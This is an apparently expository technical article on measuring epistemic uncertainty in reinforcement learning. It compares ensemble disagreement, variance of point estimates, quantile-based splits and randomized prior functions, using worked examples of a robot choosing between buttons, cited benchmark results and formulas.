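# Ensemble disagreement, variance of point estimates and representation covariance as measures of epistemic uncertainty in reinforcement learning

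## What an agent is uncertain about and why it needs a number for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its data are usually uneven. The agent may have visited one part of its environment thousands of times and another part never, yet its predictions for both may look equally definite. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model of the environment is right. A good estimate of it would show which predictions rest on too little data.

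The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure their disagreement, which is how much their predictions differ for the same input. If each member of the ensemble outputs a single number (a point estimate), the natural measure is the variance of those numbers across members. If each member outputs a vector that represents the input, the corresponding measure is the covariance matrix of those vectors across members, called the representation covariance. Whether either measure is good enough depends on what the agent predicts and how it uses the result.

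### A fork with two buttons

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of arriving in each next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Q-values at neighbouring states constrain one another through the Bellman equation, which Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

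$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

For the best possible policy, the average over the next action $a'$ becomes a maximum.

A robot is at a fork. Going left or right earns nothing and leads to a room with one button. Pressing the button ends the episode and pays either 1 or 0. The robot has pressed the left button thousands of times, and it pays 1 at random half of the time. The robot has never pressed the right button, which was made in two versions in equal numbers, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Pressing the left button has a Q-value of 0.5, so going left at the fork has a Q-value of $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Going right is worth either 0.9 or 0, depending on the version, which also averages 0.45. A robot that stores only the averages has no reason to prefer either direction.

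The robot may know the right-hand corridor perfectly and still not know the value of entering it, because that value depends on a button one step further on, which the robot is uncertain about. In large problems this dependence extends over hundreds of steps, and a neural network has to approximate the Q-values. The Deep Q-Network, a standard method of this kind, trains the network towards a temporal-difference target. This target is itself partly a prediction, because it is the sum of the observed reward and the discounted predicted value of the next state.

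### A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias

The left button behaves like a fair coin. Even someone who knew the coin's bias could not predict the next toss. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the environment and remains even when the right model is known. The right button behaves like a coin of unknown bias, with either two heads or two tails. Uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, and further tosses reduce it.

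A single predicted probability doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a learner who is certain that a coin is fair with one who considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 1/2. For reinforcement learning, *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the policy, which enters through the temporal-difference targets, as sources of aleatoric uncertainty.

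The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when the learner has only one feature but separate cleanly when it has a second, so the apparent randomness came from missing information. Researchers disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty is always reducible, but for a fixed set of candidate models the definitions are clear enough to calculate with.

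### The posterior and its substitute

The ideal object for the calculation is the posterior, the probability distribution over models that remains after the data have been taken into account. Bayes' rule gives it. For a model with parameters $w$ and data $D$,

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw,$$

where $p(w)$ is the prior, the distribution before any data. For a coin the sum is easy. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the standard deviation of the belief about the bias is 0.29. Ten tosses with five heads bring it down to 0.14, and a thousand tosses with five hundred heads to 0.016. The predicted chance of heads on the next toss is 1/2 throughout. The posterior thus records how much the learner has found out, even when the prediction has not moved.

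An agent could hold the same kind of belief about whole environments. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) does this for problems with a finite number of states, where suitable priors allow an exact update after every step. Even then, the best plan is usually too hard to compute, because it would have to account for every belief the agent might later hold. *EUBRL* keeps the belief fixed while the agent plans and updates it as new data arrive.

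With neural networks, the posterior itself is hard to compute. Evaluating $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ for one setting of the weights is straightforward, but the integral $p(D)$ runs over millions of weights and has no closed form. The settings that fit the data well also lie in many separate regions, so an approximation around one region misses the others. Sampling methods avoid computing $p(D)$, but they take a lot of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method whose samples converge to the true posterior. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

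Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it now takes about as long as ordinary training, once each run has a good starting point, and they collect successful results for image networks of 11 to 73 million parameters. Predicting with the samples still takes up to 1,000 times as much computation as predicting with a single network, by their estimate, because every prediction needs a pass through every sampled network. This is a serious obstacle for an agent that has to predict at every step and whose data keep changing.

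The practical substitute for sampling the posterior is to train an ensemble, a handful of networks with different random starting points, and treat each network as if it were a draw. How well this approximates the posterior is still contested. In the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, ensemble predictions were closer to the reference posterior than those of standard variational inference (which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior), but still differed from it. Sommer and Rügamer accept ensembles as a strong baseline but consider them a valid approximation only in special cases. Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, proves that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a prior that is learned from the data and puts all its weight on a few points. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the averaging is exact under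 a prior concentrated on the trained networks, which hardly anyone would have chosen beforehand.

The practical case for ensembles is stronger than the theoretical one. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports that, for networks that make predictions from tables of data, a plain ensemble delivered most of the attainable gain with equal computation at prediction time and no sampler to tune.

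### Splitting the total uncertainty

Given a posterior, or an ensemble in its place, two identities separate the epistemic part from the rest. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derive both for neural networks. Let $y$ be the outcome for an input $x$. The law of total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

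In words, the total variance is the variance of the models' mean predictions plus the average variance that each model predicts. The second identity uses entropy $H$, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is:

$$H(y \mid x) = \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(y \mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Total entropy equals expected entropy plus mutual information. The mutual information $I$ is the epistemic term. It measures how much the agent expects to learn about which model is right by observing $y$.

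For a toss that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the two identities give the following values.

| State of knowledge | Total variance | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair (left button) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every bias equally likely | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
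| Always or never pays (right button) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are identical in all three rows. Only the split distinguishes a button worth investigating from one that has nothing left to teach.

With an ensemble, averages over the members replace averages over the posterior. The mutual information, for instance, becomes the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. Computing this requires members that output whole distributions, because means alone give only the epistemic variance.

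According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two epistemic terms roughly match when each model predicts something close to a bell curve of constant width, and diverge when the predictions have several peaks or very uneven spread. The variance can also be split in more than one way. For agents that predict the quantiles of future reward, *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) takes the variance across members at each quantile and averages it over quantiles. This measure is above zero for two members with equal means and different spreads, whereas the variance of their means is zero. Any reported "epistemic variance" therefore needs its formula stated.

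### Bonus, draw and penalty

Agents use the number in three ways, and each makes a different demand on it.

An exploration bonus adds the uncertainty to the reward, so that the agent seeks out what it does not know. At the fork, the epistemic standard deviation is 0 for going left and 0.45 for going right. With a bonus weight of $\eta$, going right scores $0.45 + 0.45\eta$ against 0.45 for going left, so the robot goes right for any positive $\eta$. This is a good choice because the robot can keep pressing the right button if it gives a reward and return to the left one if it doesn't. After the first try, its expected reward is 0.75 per episode instead of 0.5.

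The bonus worked here because it put the two directions in the right order. Doubling every uncertainty would have changed nothing, and the designer can generally absorb a constant factor into $\eta$. The bonus mainly has to rank inputs correctly, and ranking them by total uncertainty is not adequate. Depeweg and colleagues tested this in active learning, where a model chooses which data to collect next. On a simulated system with noisy transitions, choosing by mutual information gave a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18 after 150 rounds, compared with 0.57 when choosing by total entropy. The two methods performed almost equally on another task, where both quantities rose in the same places.

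A correct ranking is necessary but not enough, however, because the agent also weighs the bonus against real rewards, so the bonus's relative sizes matter too. Ma and Lee prove guarantees for their method when uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits, which is a stronger condition than correct order.

In Thompson sampling, the agent instead draws one plausible model at random from the posterior, acts as if it were true, and updates the posterior with what happens. With an ensemble, as Charpentier and colleagues describe, this means picking one member and following its Q-values. The drawn model has to be plausible as a whole, which separate variances cannot ensure. Suppose the right-hand room has two buttons, and the installer connected exactly one of them. Each button on its own has an epistemic variance of 0.25. But if the robot draws the state of each button independently,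 half of its draws will have both buttons live or both dead, which is impossible. The robot would also miss that pressing one button reveals the state of both.

Predictions of single outcomes lack the joint distribution, which gives the probability of combinations of outcomes. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a case with $A$ actions. All but one are known to give a reward half of the time, and the last gives a reward either always or never. An agent that predicts only one outcome at a time cannot tell the last action from the others. Its regret (the reward lost by not acting optimally from the start) grows in proportion to $A$, while the regret of exact Thompson sampling stays bounded.

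A method's good single predictions are no evidence that its joint predictions are good. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on small artificial classification problems. For one prediction at a time, a single network, a plain ensemble and an ensemble with randomized prior functions (a fixed random network added to each member) had almost the same error, between 0.128 and 0.129. For ten predictions taken jointly, the errors were 1.367, 1.356 and 1.015, so the plain ensemble was barely better than the single network.

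The third use is to penalize uncertain actions when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Such an agent tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated, and it cannot gather new experience to correct the error. A common remedy is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimated value. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more general version. The method treats the ensemble members' Q-values in a state as a distribution over vectors with one entry per action, derives a set of plausible vectors from it, and requires the policy to perform well across that set.

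An agent learning from a fixed dataset needs to know the size of its uncertainties as well as their order. Suppose one action has a well-supported value of 0.4 and another has an estimated value of 0.6 based on a few records. If the reported standard deviation of the second is 0.1, subtracting it leaves 0.5 and the agent takes the second action. If it is 0.3, subtracting it leaves 0.3 and the agent takes the first. The second action is the more uncertain one in both cases, but the agent's choice changes with the size of the standard deviation. An exploring agent that gets the scale wrong wastes some time and then collects the data that correct the error. An agent with a fixed dataset collects no new data, so the designer has to get the scale right before the agent acts.

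## The variance of point estimates and what it leaves out

If each ensemble member predicts one number, the only disagreement an agent can measure is the variance of those numbers. Members that predict whole distributions can disagree in more ways, and the standard method for building ensembles of neural networks uses such members. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this method as a simpler alternative to approximating the posterior.

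### The deep-ensemble recipe

To predict a number $y$ from an input $x$, the recipe has four steps.

1. Give each network two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which together define a normal distribution for $y$.
2. Train the network to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the observed values, which is, up to a constant, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$.
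3. Do this for $M$ networks with different random starting weights, each of which sees the whole dataset in its own random order. The suggested default is $M = 5$.
4. Average the $M$ predicted distributions with equal weight, and summarize the resulting mixture by its mean and variance.

The first part of the loss grows when the predicted variance is too large, and the second becomes large wherever the network makes errors but predicts too small a variance. On average, the loss is lowest when the network predicts the true mean and variance, whereas a network trained on squared error alone learns only the mean.

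An optional step in the recipe adds slightly altered inputs chosen to raise the loss, but it made no significant difference on the regression benchmarks. Another common way to make members differ is to train each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and training on these samples made the results worse in these experiments.

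The variance of the mixture is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\big) - \mu_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{average predicted variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{variance of means}},$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. This is the law of total variance applied to the ensemble. If five members predict means of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each with a variance of 1, the variance of means is 2 and the total is 3. The "variance of point estimates" in reinforcement learning is only the second term.

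Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested what happens without the first term by training five networks on squared error to predict the release years of songs, with the variance of the predictions as the only measure of uncertainty. Intervals meant to contain the true year for 80% of the test songs contained it for only 20%. If the errors were roughly normal, the reported standard deviation was about a fifth of what it should have been. Networks that also learned a variance were well calibrated, meaning their intervals contained the true year about as often as intended.

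This result compares an epistemic quantity with the total error, and the two should differ whenever outcomes are noisy. Five networks can correctly agree on the average year for songs with a certain sound even when the years of individual songs vary widely. The experiment therefore rules out the variance of means as a prediction interval, but it doesn't show how well that variance measures epistemic uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace slow engineering simulations, also distinguishes ensemble spread from a calibrated error interval. It notes that ensemble members that converge to similar solutions give narrow estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

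### Equal means, different spreads

Three quantities are easily confused. The variance that a single network predicts estimates the noise in the outcome, and doesn't require an ensemble. The variance of means across ensemble members measures how much their predictions of the average outcome differ. Disagreement between whole predicted distributions also includes differences in spread and shape. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between each member's prediction and the ensemble's average. The mean of these divergences equals the mutual information.

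Suppose two ensemble members predict normal distributions with mean 0, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 9. The first puts about 95% of its probability between −2 and 2, and the second between −6 and 6. They disagree, but the variance of their means is 0. The deep-ensemble formula gives a total variance of $(1+9)/2 = 5$ and counts all of it as aleatoric.

Comparing the members quantile by quantile gives a different split. If $z$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution, the members' values for that quantile are $z$ and $3z$. For the 90% quantile, for example, they are 1.28 and 3.84. Their average is $2z$ and each is $|z|$ away from it, so the variance across members is $z^2$. The epistemic part is the average of $z^2$ over all quantiles, which is 1. The averaged quantiles $2z$ belong to a normal distribution with variance 4, which is the aleatoric part.

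The table compares this pair of members with two other pairs that have the same total variance of 5. $N(a, b)$ is the normal distribution with mean $a$ and variance $b$.

| Predictions of the two members | Average predicted variance | Variance of means | Epistemic part by quantiles | Aleatoric part by quantiles | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0,5)$ and $N(0,5)$ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
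| $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$ | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,9)$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.27 |

When the members differ only in their means, the quantile split agrees with the deep-ensemble formula. When they differ in spread, the quantile split moves some of the variance from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part. The resulting aleatoric variance of 4 is lower than the noise variance the agent should expect to remain if it found out which member was right. That variance would be either 1 or 9, which averages 5. *JUCAL* (2026), which treats classification, also describes members that disagree about the aleatoric uncertainty, and recommends treating such cases in practice as high epistemic uncertainty.

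### When the variance of means is enough

Whether a variance of 0 is a mistake in the equal-means example depends on what the prediction will be used for. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that measures of uncertainty follow from the choice of loss and need no separate justification. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives a usable version of this idea, in which epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss from not knowing the right model.

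Under squared error, the best prediction in the example is 0 whichever member is right. Finding out which one is right would not reduce the expected error of 5, so 0 is the correct value for the epistemic uncertainty. Under log loss, which scores the whole predicted distribution, finding out would reduce the expected loss by 0.27 bits. Ma and Lee give a single definition for reinforcement learning that covers both losses, with the variance of means and the mutual information as special cases.

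The variance of means is therefore the right quantity for an agent that maximizes only expected reward, because a Q-value is a mean. It also leaves nothing out when the mean determines the whole distribution. The buttons at the fork give a reward of either 1 or 0, so two ensemble members that predict the same average reward also predict the same distribution. The same holds for normally distributed outcomes with a known, constant variance.

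The variance of the ensemble members' mean estimates is not enough for a risk-averse agent, since two members with equal means may disagree about how bad the worst outcomes are. It is also not enough for an agent that has to choose which data to learn from, because the agent learns less from each noisy sample and the variance of the means does not measure noise.

Measures of disagreement between whole distributions can respond to differences that do not matter. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes classifiers that agree on the likely classes and differ only about very unlikely ones. Divergences between their predictions rise substantially, although the decision is not in doubt. The paper instead uses the margin between the top-ranked classes, adjusted for the variance across ensemble members.

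No measure of disagreement, on means or on distributions, detects an error that all members share. The decomposition by Alamri and colleagues makes this explicit. For squared error, with true mean $\mu_p$, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_m\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim q_m}\big[(\hat y - \mu_p)^2\big] = (\mu_* - \mu_p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_m(\mu_m) + \mathbb{E}_m[\sigma_m^2],$$

where $\hat y$ is an outcome drawn from member $m$'s predicted distribution $q_m$. An agent can compute the last two terms from the ensemble. The first, the squared error of the average prediction, requires the truth.

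### Three, five or ten members

Even where the variance of means is the right quantity, an ensemble with few members gives only a rough estimate of it. If the members' predictions for an input are independent draws from a normal distribution, their sample variance, which divides by $M-1$, has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$. The table gives this error and the range that contains the estimate 95% of the time. It also gives the chance of ranking two inputs in the wrong order when one has twice the variance of the other and the two estimates are independent.

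| Members | Relative standard error | Estimated variance as a multiple of the true one (95% range) | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.03 to 3.7 | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.8 | 26% |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.1 | 16% |

With five ensemble members, an exploration bonus based on this variance ranks two states in the wrong order about a quarter of the time when their true variances differ by a factor of two. Returning to a state does not correct the error, because the estimate stays the same until further training changes the members. The deep-ensemble formula also divides by $M$, where an unbiased estimate would divide by $M-1$, so on average it understates the variance of means by a third with three members and by a tenth with ten.

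The worst cases are inputs on which the members agree by chance. The benchmark results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues show their effect for networks trained on squared error. On a dataset of Boston house prices, going from five members to ten left the typical error of the average prediction unchanged at 3.1 but lowered the negative log-likelihood from 17.3 to 10.6. This loss divides the squared error by the reported variance, so a variance that is too small by chance can make it very large. For normal members and a variance that divides by $M$, one over the variance averages 2.5 times its true value with five members and 1.4 times with ten. This difference alone would cut the loss by a factor of about 1.75, and on five of the datasets the loss fell by factors between 1.4 and 1.8. With three members the average is infinite, which is a reason never to divide by a variance from so few.

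Advice on the number of members varies. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses ten in its benchmark. On a question-answering task in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), four members generally gave epistemic estimates as good as those from ten. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) tested networks that predict the energies of materials. It took 32 members for the uncertainty measures to stabilize on all datasets, and calibration on one dataset occasionally failed even with 64.

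These results are compatible with the table. A score for a whole test set averages over many inputs, so errors at single inputs partly cancel and four ensemble members can look sufficient. An agent, however, acts on the estimate for its current state, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

### Two networks with many quantiles

Larger ensembles require more computation. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that needs only two networks. It uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of the return, the discounted sum of rewards whose mean is the Q-value. Each network has $N$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$, one for each of $N$ evenly spaced quantiles. The training loss weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, it penalizes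 an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the output moves toward the value that 90% of returns fall below.

With $i$ running over the quantiles and $\theta$ over networks drawn from the posterior, the two parts of the uncertainty are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big).$$

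This is the quantile-by-quantile split from the equal-means example, and Clements and colleagues prove that the parts always add up to the total variance. To estimate them, they draw two networks $A$ and $B$ and compute

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A - y_i^B)^2\big], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A, y_i^B\big).$$

On average, half the squared difference between two independent draws equals the variance. The covariance estimates the aleatoric part because independent errors in the two networks cancel on average, leaving only the variation that both networks have learned.

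For the members with variances 1 and 9, the estimator gives an epistemic uncertainty of 2 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 3, whereas the earlier calculation gave 1 and 4. The results differ because the earlier calculation treated the two members as the only possible models, while the estimator treats them as a random sample. If the posterior consists of these two models in equal shares, two independent draws pick the same model half of the time, and the epistemic estimate is then 0 and the aleatoric estimate 1 or 9. In the other half of cases, the estimates are 2 and 3. The averages over all cases are 1 and 4, which match the earlier calculation.

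Even if the estimate is correct on average, a single comparison between two networks is imprecise, with a relative standard error of 141%. Repeating the comparison at each of $N$ quantiles reduces this error to $\sqrt{2/N}$ if the errors at the quantiles are independent, normal and equally large. With 50 quantiles, the relative standard error is 20%, and an ensemble of point estimates would need 51 members to match it. Clements and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimator shrinks at least in proportion to $1/N$ when the outputs are uncorrelated, and report that a few tens of quantiles are enough in practice.

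The accuracy of the epistemic estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the outputs are uncorrelated. In the equal-means example, the errors at different quantiles are perfectly correlated, so the estimate is always 0 or 2 and never close to 1, however many quantiles there are. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that if both networks overestimate every quantile, the estimate will probably be too low. They compared one network with 20 outputs to an ensemble of 20 networks on a small regression problem. With 10 units per layer, the single network's outputs were strongly correlated and its uncertainty estimates were poor, but with 100 units its estimates came close to the ensemble's.

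Reinforcement learning adds a source of correlation that this regression test does not include. Clements and colleagues train both networks on temporal-difference targets computed from the average of the two networks' quantiles. An error in a shared target pushes both networks in the same direction, so the difference between them does not reveal it.

### Choosing which experience to replay

Agents can use the decomposition to explore, but *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* uses it to choose which past transitions to train on. Many agents store their transitions (each a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and train on them repeatedly. A common method, prioritized replay, picks the transitions with the largest temporal-difference error, the gap between the target and the current prediction. This method fails when rewards are noisy. The left button at the fork gives a reward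 of 0 or 1 at random, so even the correct prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time, and the robot would keep replaying a transition from which it has nothing left to learn.

The new method estimates the epistemic part $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ and the aleatoric part $\hat{\mathcal{A}}$ by quantiles, as above. It then adds the squared distance $\delta^2$ between the target and the ensemble's average prediction to the epistemic part. This addition is a response to shared error: if all members started out identical, their disagreement would be 0 however wrong they were. The priority of a transition is

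$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\hat{\mathcal{E}} + \delta^2}{\hat{\mathcal{A}}}\right).$$

The formula comes from a simple case of Bayesian learning. If the belief about a mean is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and one observation has noise variance $\sigma_x^2$, the observation reduces the entropy of the belief by $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+\sigma^2/\sigma_x^2)$. For a belief with variance 1, an observation reduces the entropy by 0.5 bits if its noise variance is 1, and by 0.007 bits if its noise variance is 100.

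Replaying by the numerator alone did not give satisfactory results. According to the paper, this is because the size of the epistemic uncertainty does not show how easily data can reduce it. The equations suggest a second reason, which is that $\delta^2$ also contains noise because the target includes the random reward. Once the robot has learned what the left button pays, $\delta^2$ and $\hat{\mathcal{A}}$ are both 0.25 and the priority is 0.5 bits. A button that paid 0 or 100 at random would have the same priority, even though its temporal-difference error would be a hundred times as large. Dividing by $\hat{\mathcal{A}}$ removes the effect of the noise's scale, but a fully learned noisy transition still has a priority above zero.

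The first test was a choice among five options that each had an average reward of 2, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Replay by temporal-difference error concentrated on the noisy options. The new priority led to smaller errors in the estimated averages and did about as well as an ideal priority that used the true error of each estimate. Replay that favoured rarely sampled options did better than replay by temporal-difference error but worse than the new priority, because the number of samples does not show how much each sample improved the estimate.

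The main test used 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. The agent had ten sets of quantile outputs on top of a shared network, and each set learned from a random half of the transitions. Its median score relative to human players was higher than those of an agent with standard prioritized replay and an agent with a single quantile network. Training took about 162 hours, compared with about 150 for those two agents. Agents with the same architecture scored lower when they replayed transitions by temporal-difference error, by epistemic uncertainty without the division, or uniformly at random, so the gain did not come from the ensemble alone.

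The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The researchers tuned three training settings for their method on five games, while the standard agents kept their published settings. The paper's examples of vastly better performance, Asterix and Chopper Command, are both among those five games. In a smaller test with another distributional algorithm, C51, performance clearly improved on four of five games, but the researchers had picked games where earlier results suggested that ordinary prioritized replay did not help.

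## When disagreement equals posterior uncertainty

Ensemble disagreement after training depends partly on how far apart the members started. Posterior uncertainty doesn't depend on where training started, so the two can differ widely. For a linear model, both have exact formulas.

### Directions without data

A linear model with $d$ weights $w$ predicts $x \cdot w$ for an input vector $x$. Suppose an agent has $n < d$ noise-free observations, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Each ensemble member starts from random weights $w_0$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$. Gradient descent then reduces the member's squared error to zero.

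Every step of gradient descent adds a combination of the observed inputs to the weights, so the weights move only in directions that the data span. In those directions all members end at the same values. In directions perpendicular to every observed input, the weights stay where they started. If $P$ projects a vector onto these perpendicular directions, the trained weights are $w_\infty = w_{\text{data}} + P w_0$, where $w_{\text{data}}$ is the same for all members. The variance of their predictions at a query $x_*$ is therefore

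$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ensemble}} = \alpha^2 \lVert P x_* \rVert^2.$$

The Bayesian posterior variance has the same form. If the prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, the observations fix the weights in the directions they span and leave the prior unchanged in all others. The posterior variance is then $\tau^2 \lVert P x_* \rVert^2$, so the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the posterior variance. Engineers usually choose $\alpha$ to make training run smoothly, while $\tau$ expresses how large the true weights could be.

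In two dimensions, suppose the only observation has input $(1,0)$ and outcome 2. Every member learns a first weight of 2 and keeps its initial second weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the variances are as follows.

| Query | Part the data do not span | Its squared length | Ensemble variance | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
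| (1, 3) | (0, 3) | 9 | 0.09 | 9 |

The ensemble underestimates the variance by a factor of 100 but ranks the queries correctly, so a larger weight on the exploration bonus can compensate.

Thompson sampling has no such weight. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), the agent tries uncertain actions because their values vary from one sampled model to the next. Suppose the query $(1,1)$ describes an action with an expected value of 2, and another action is known to be worth 2.3. The uncertain action has the higher value in 38% of models drawn from the posterior, but in only 0.13% of those drawn from the ensemble's distribution. With five members, the chance that at least one gives it the higher value is 91% at the posterior's scale and 0.7% at the ensemble's.

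### Setting the scale with a prior function

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let designers set this scale directly. Each ensemble member has its own fixed random network, called a prior function, and training adjusts the member until the sum of the two fits the data. Away from the data, the fixed networks keep the ensemble's predictions different from one another.

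In the linear example, adding a prior function with random weights of scale $\tau$ raises the ensemble variance to $(\alpha^2 + \tau^2)\lVert P x_* \rVert^2$. For the query $(1,1)$, the ensemble variance is 1.01, close to the posterior variance of 1. The designer can set the scale through the prior function and choose $\alpha$ based only on training.

Noisy observations require two more changes. For a linear model with noise variance $\sigma^2$, Osband and colleagues prove that the following procedure produces an exact draw from the posterior.

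1. Draw a weight vector $\tilde\theta$ from the prior.
2. Add fresh random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every observed outcome $y_i$, which gives a perturbed label $\tilde y_i$.
3. Find the weights $\theta$ that minimize $\sum_i (\tilde y_i - x_i \cdot \theta)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert \theta - \tilde\theta \rVert^2$.

The last term anchors the member to its own draw from the prior. A model with a single weight shows why both the noise and the anchor are necessary. Let all $n$ inputs be 1, with $\sigma = \tau = 1$. The minimum is at $\theta = (\tilde\theta + \sum_i \tilde y_i)/(n+1)$, and its variance across members is

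$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}}_{\text{anchors}} + \underbrace{\frac{n}{(n+1)^2}}_{\text{perturbed labels}} = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is the posterior variance. With nine observations, the anchors contribute 0.01 and the perturbed labels 0.09. An ensemble without perturbed labels would thus report a tenth of the correct variance. An ensemble that pulled every member towards 0 instead of towards its own draw would be nearly right here, but with no observations its variance would be 0 instead of 1.

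*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) anchors each neural network in the ensemble to its own initial weights, because a network behaves like a linear model only near those weights. This also avoids storing a separate draw as the anchor.

Adding a prior function to the output and anchoring the weights are equivalent for a linear model, but not for deep networks. Osband and colleagues compared them on a family of grids in which only one sequence of $N$ moves leads to a reward, and every correct move before the end carries a small negative reward. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn the task. With ensembles of 20 networks, only the additive prior function scaled to large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Anchoring the weights gave little or no benefit. They suggest that a penalty on the many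 weights of a large network controls its outputs only loosely.

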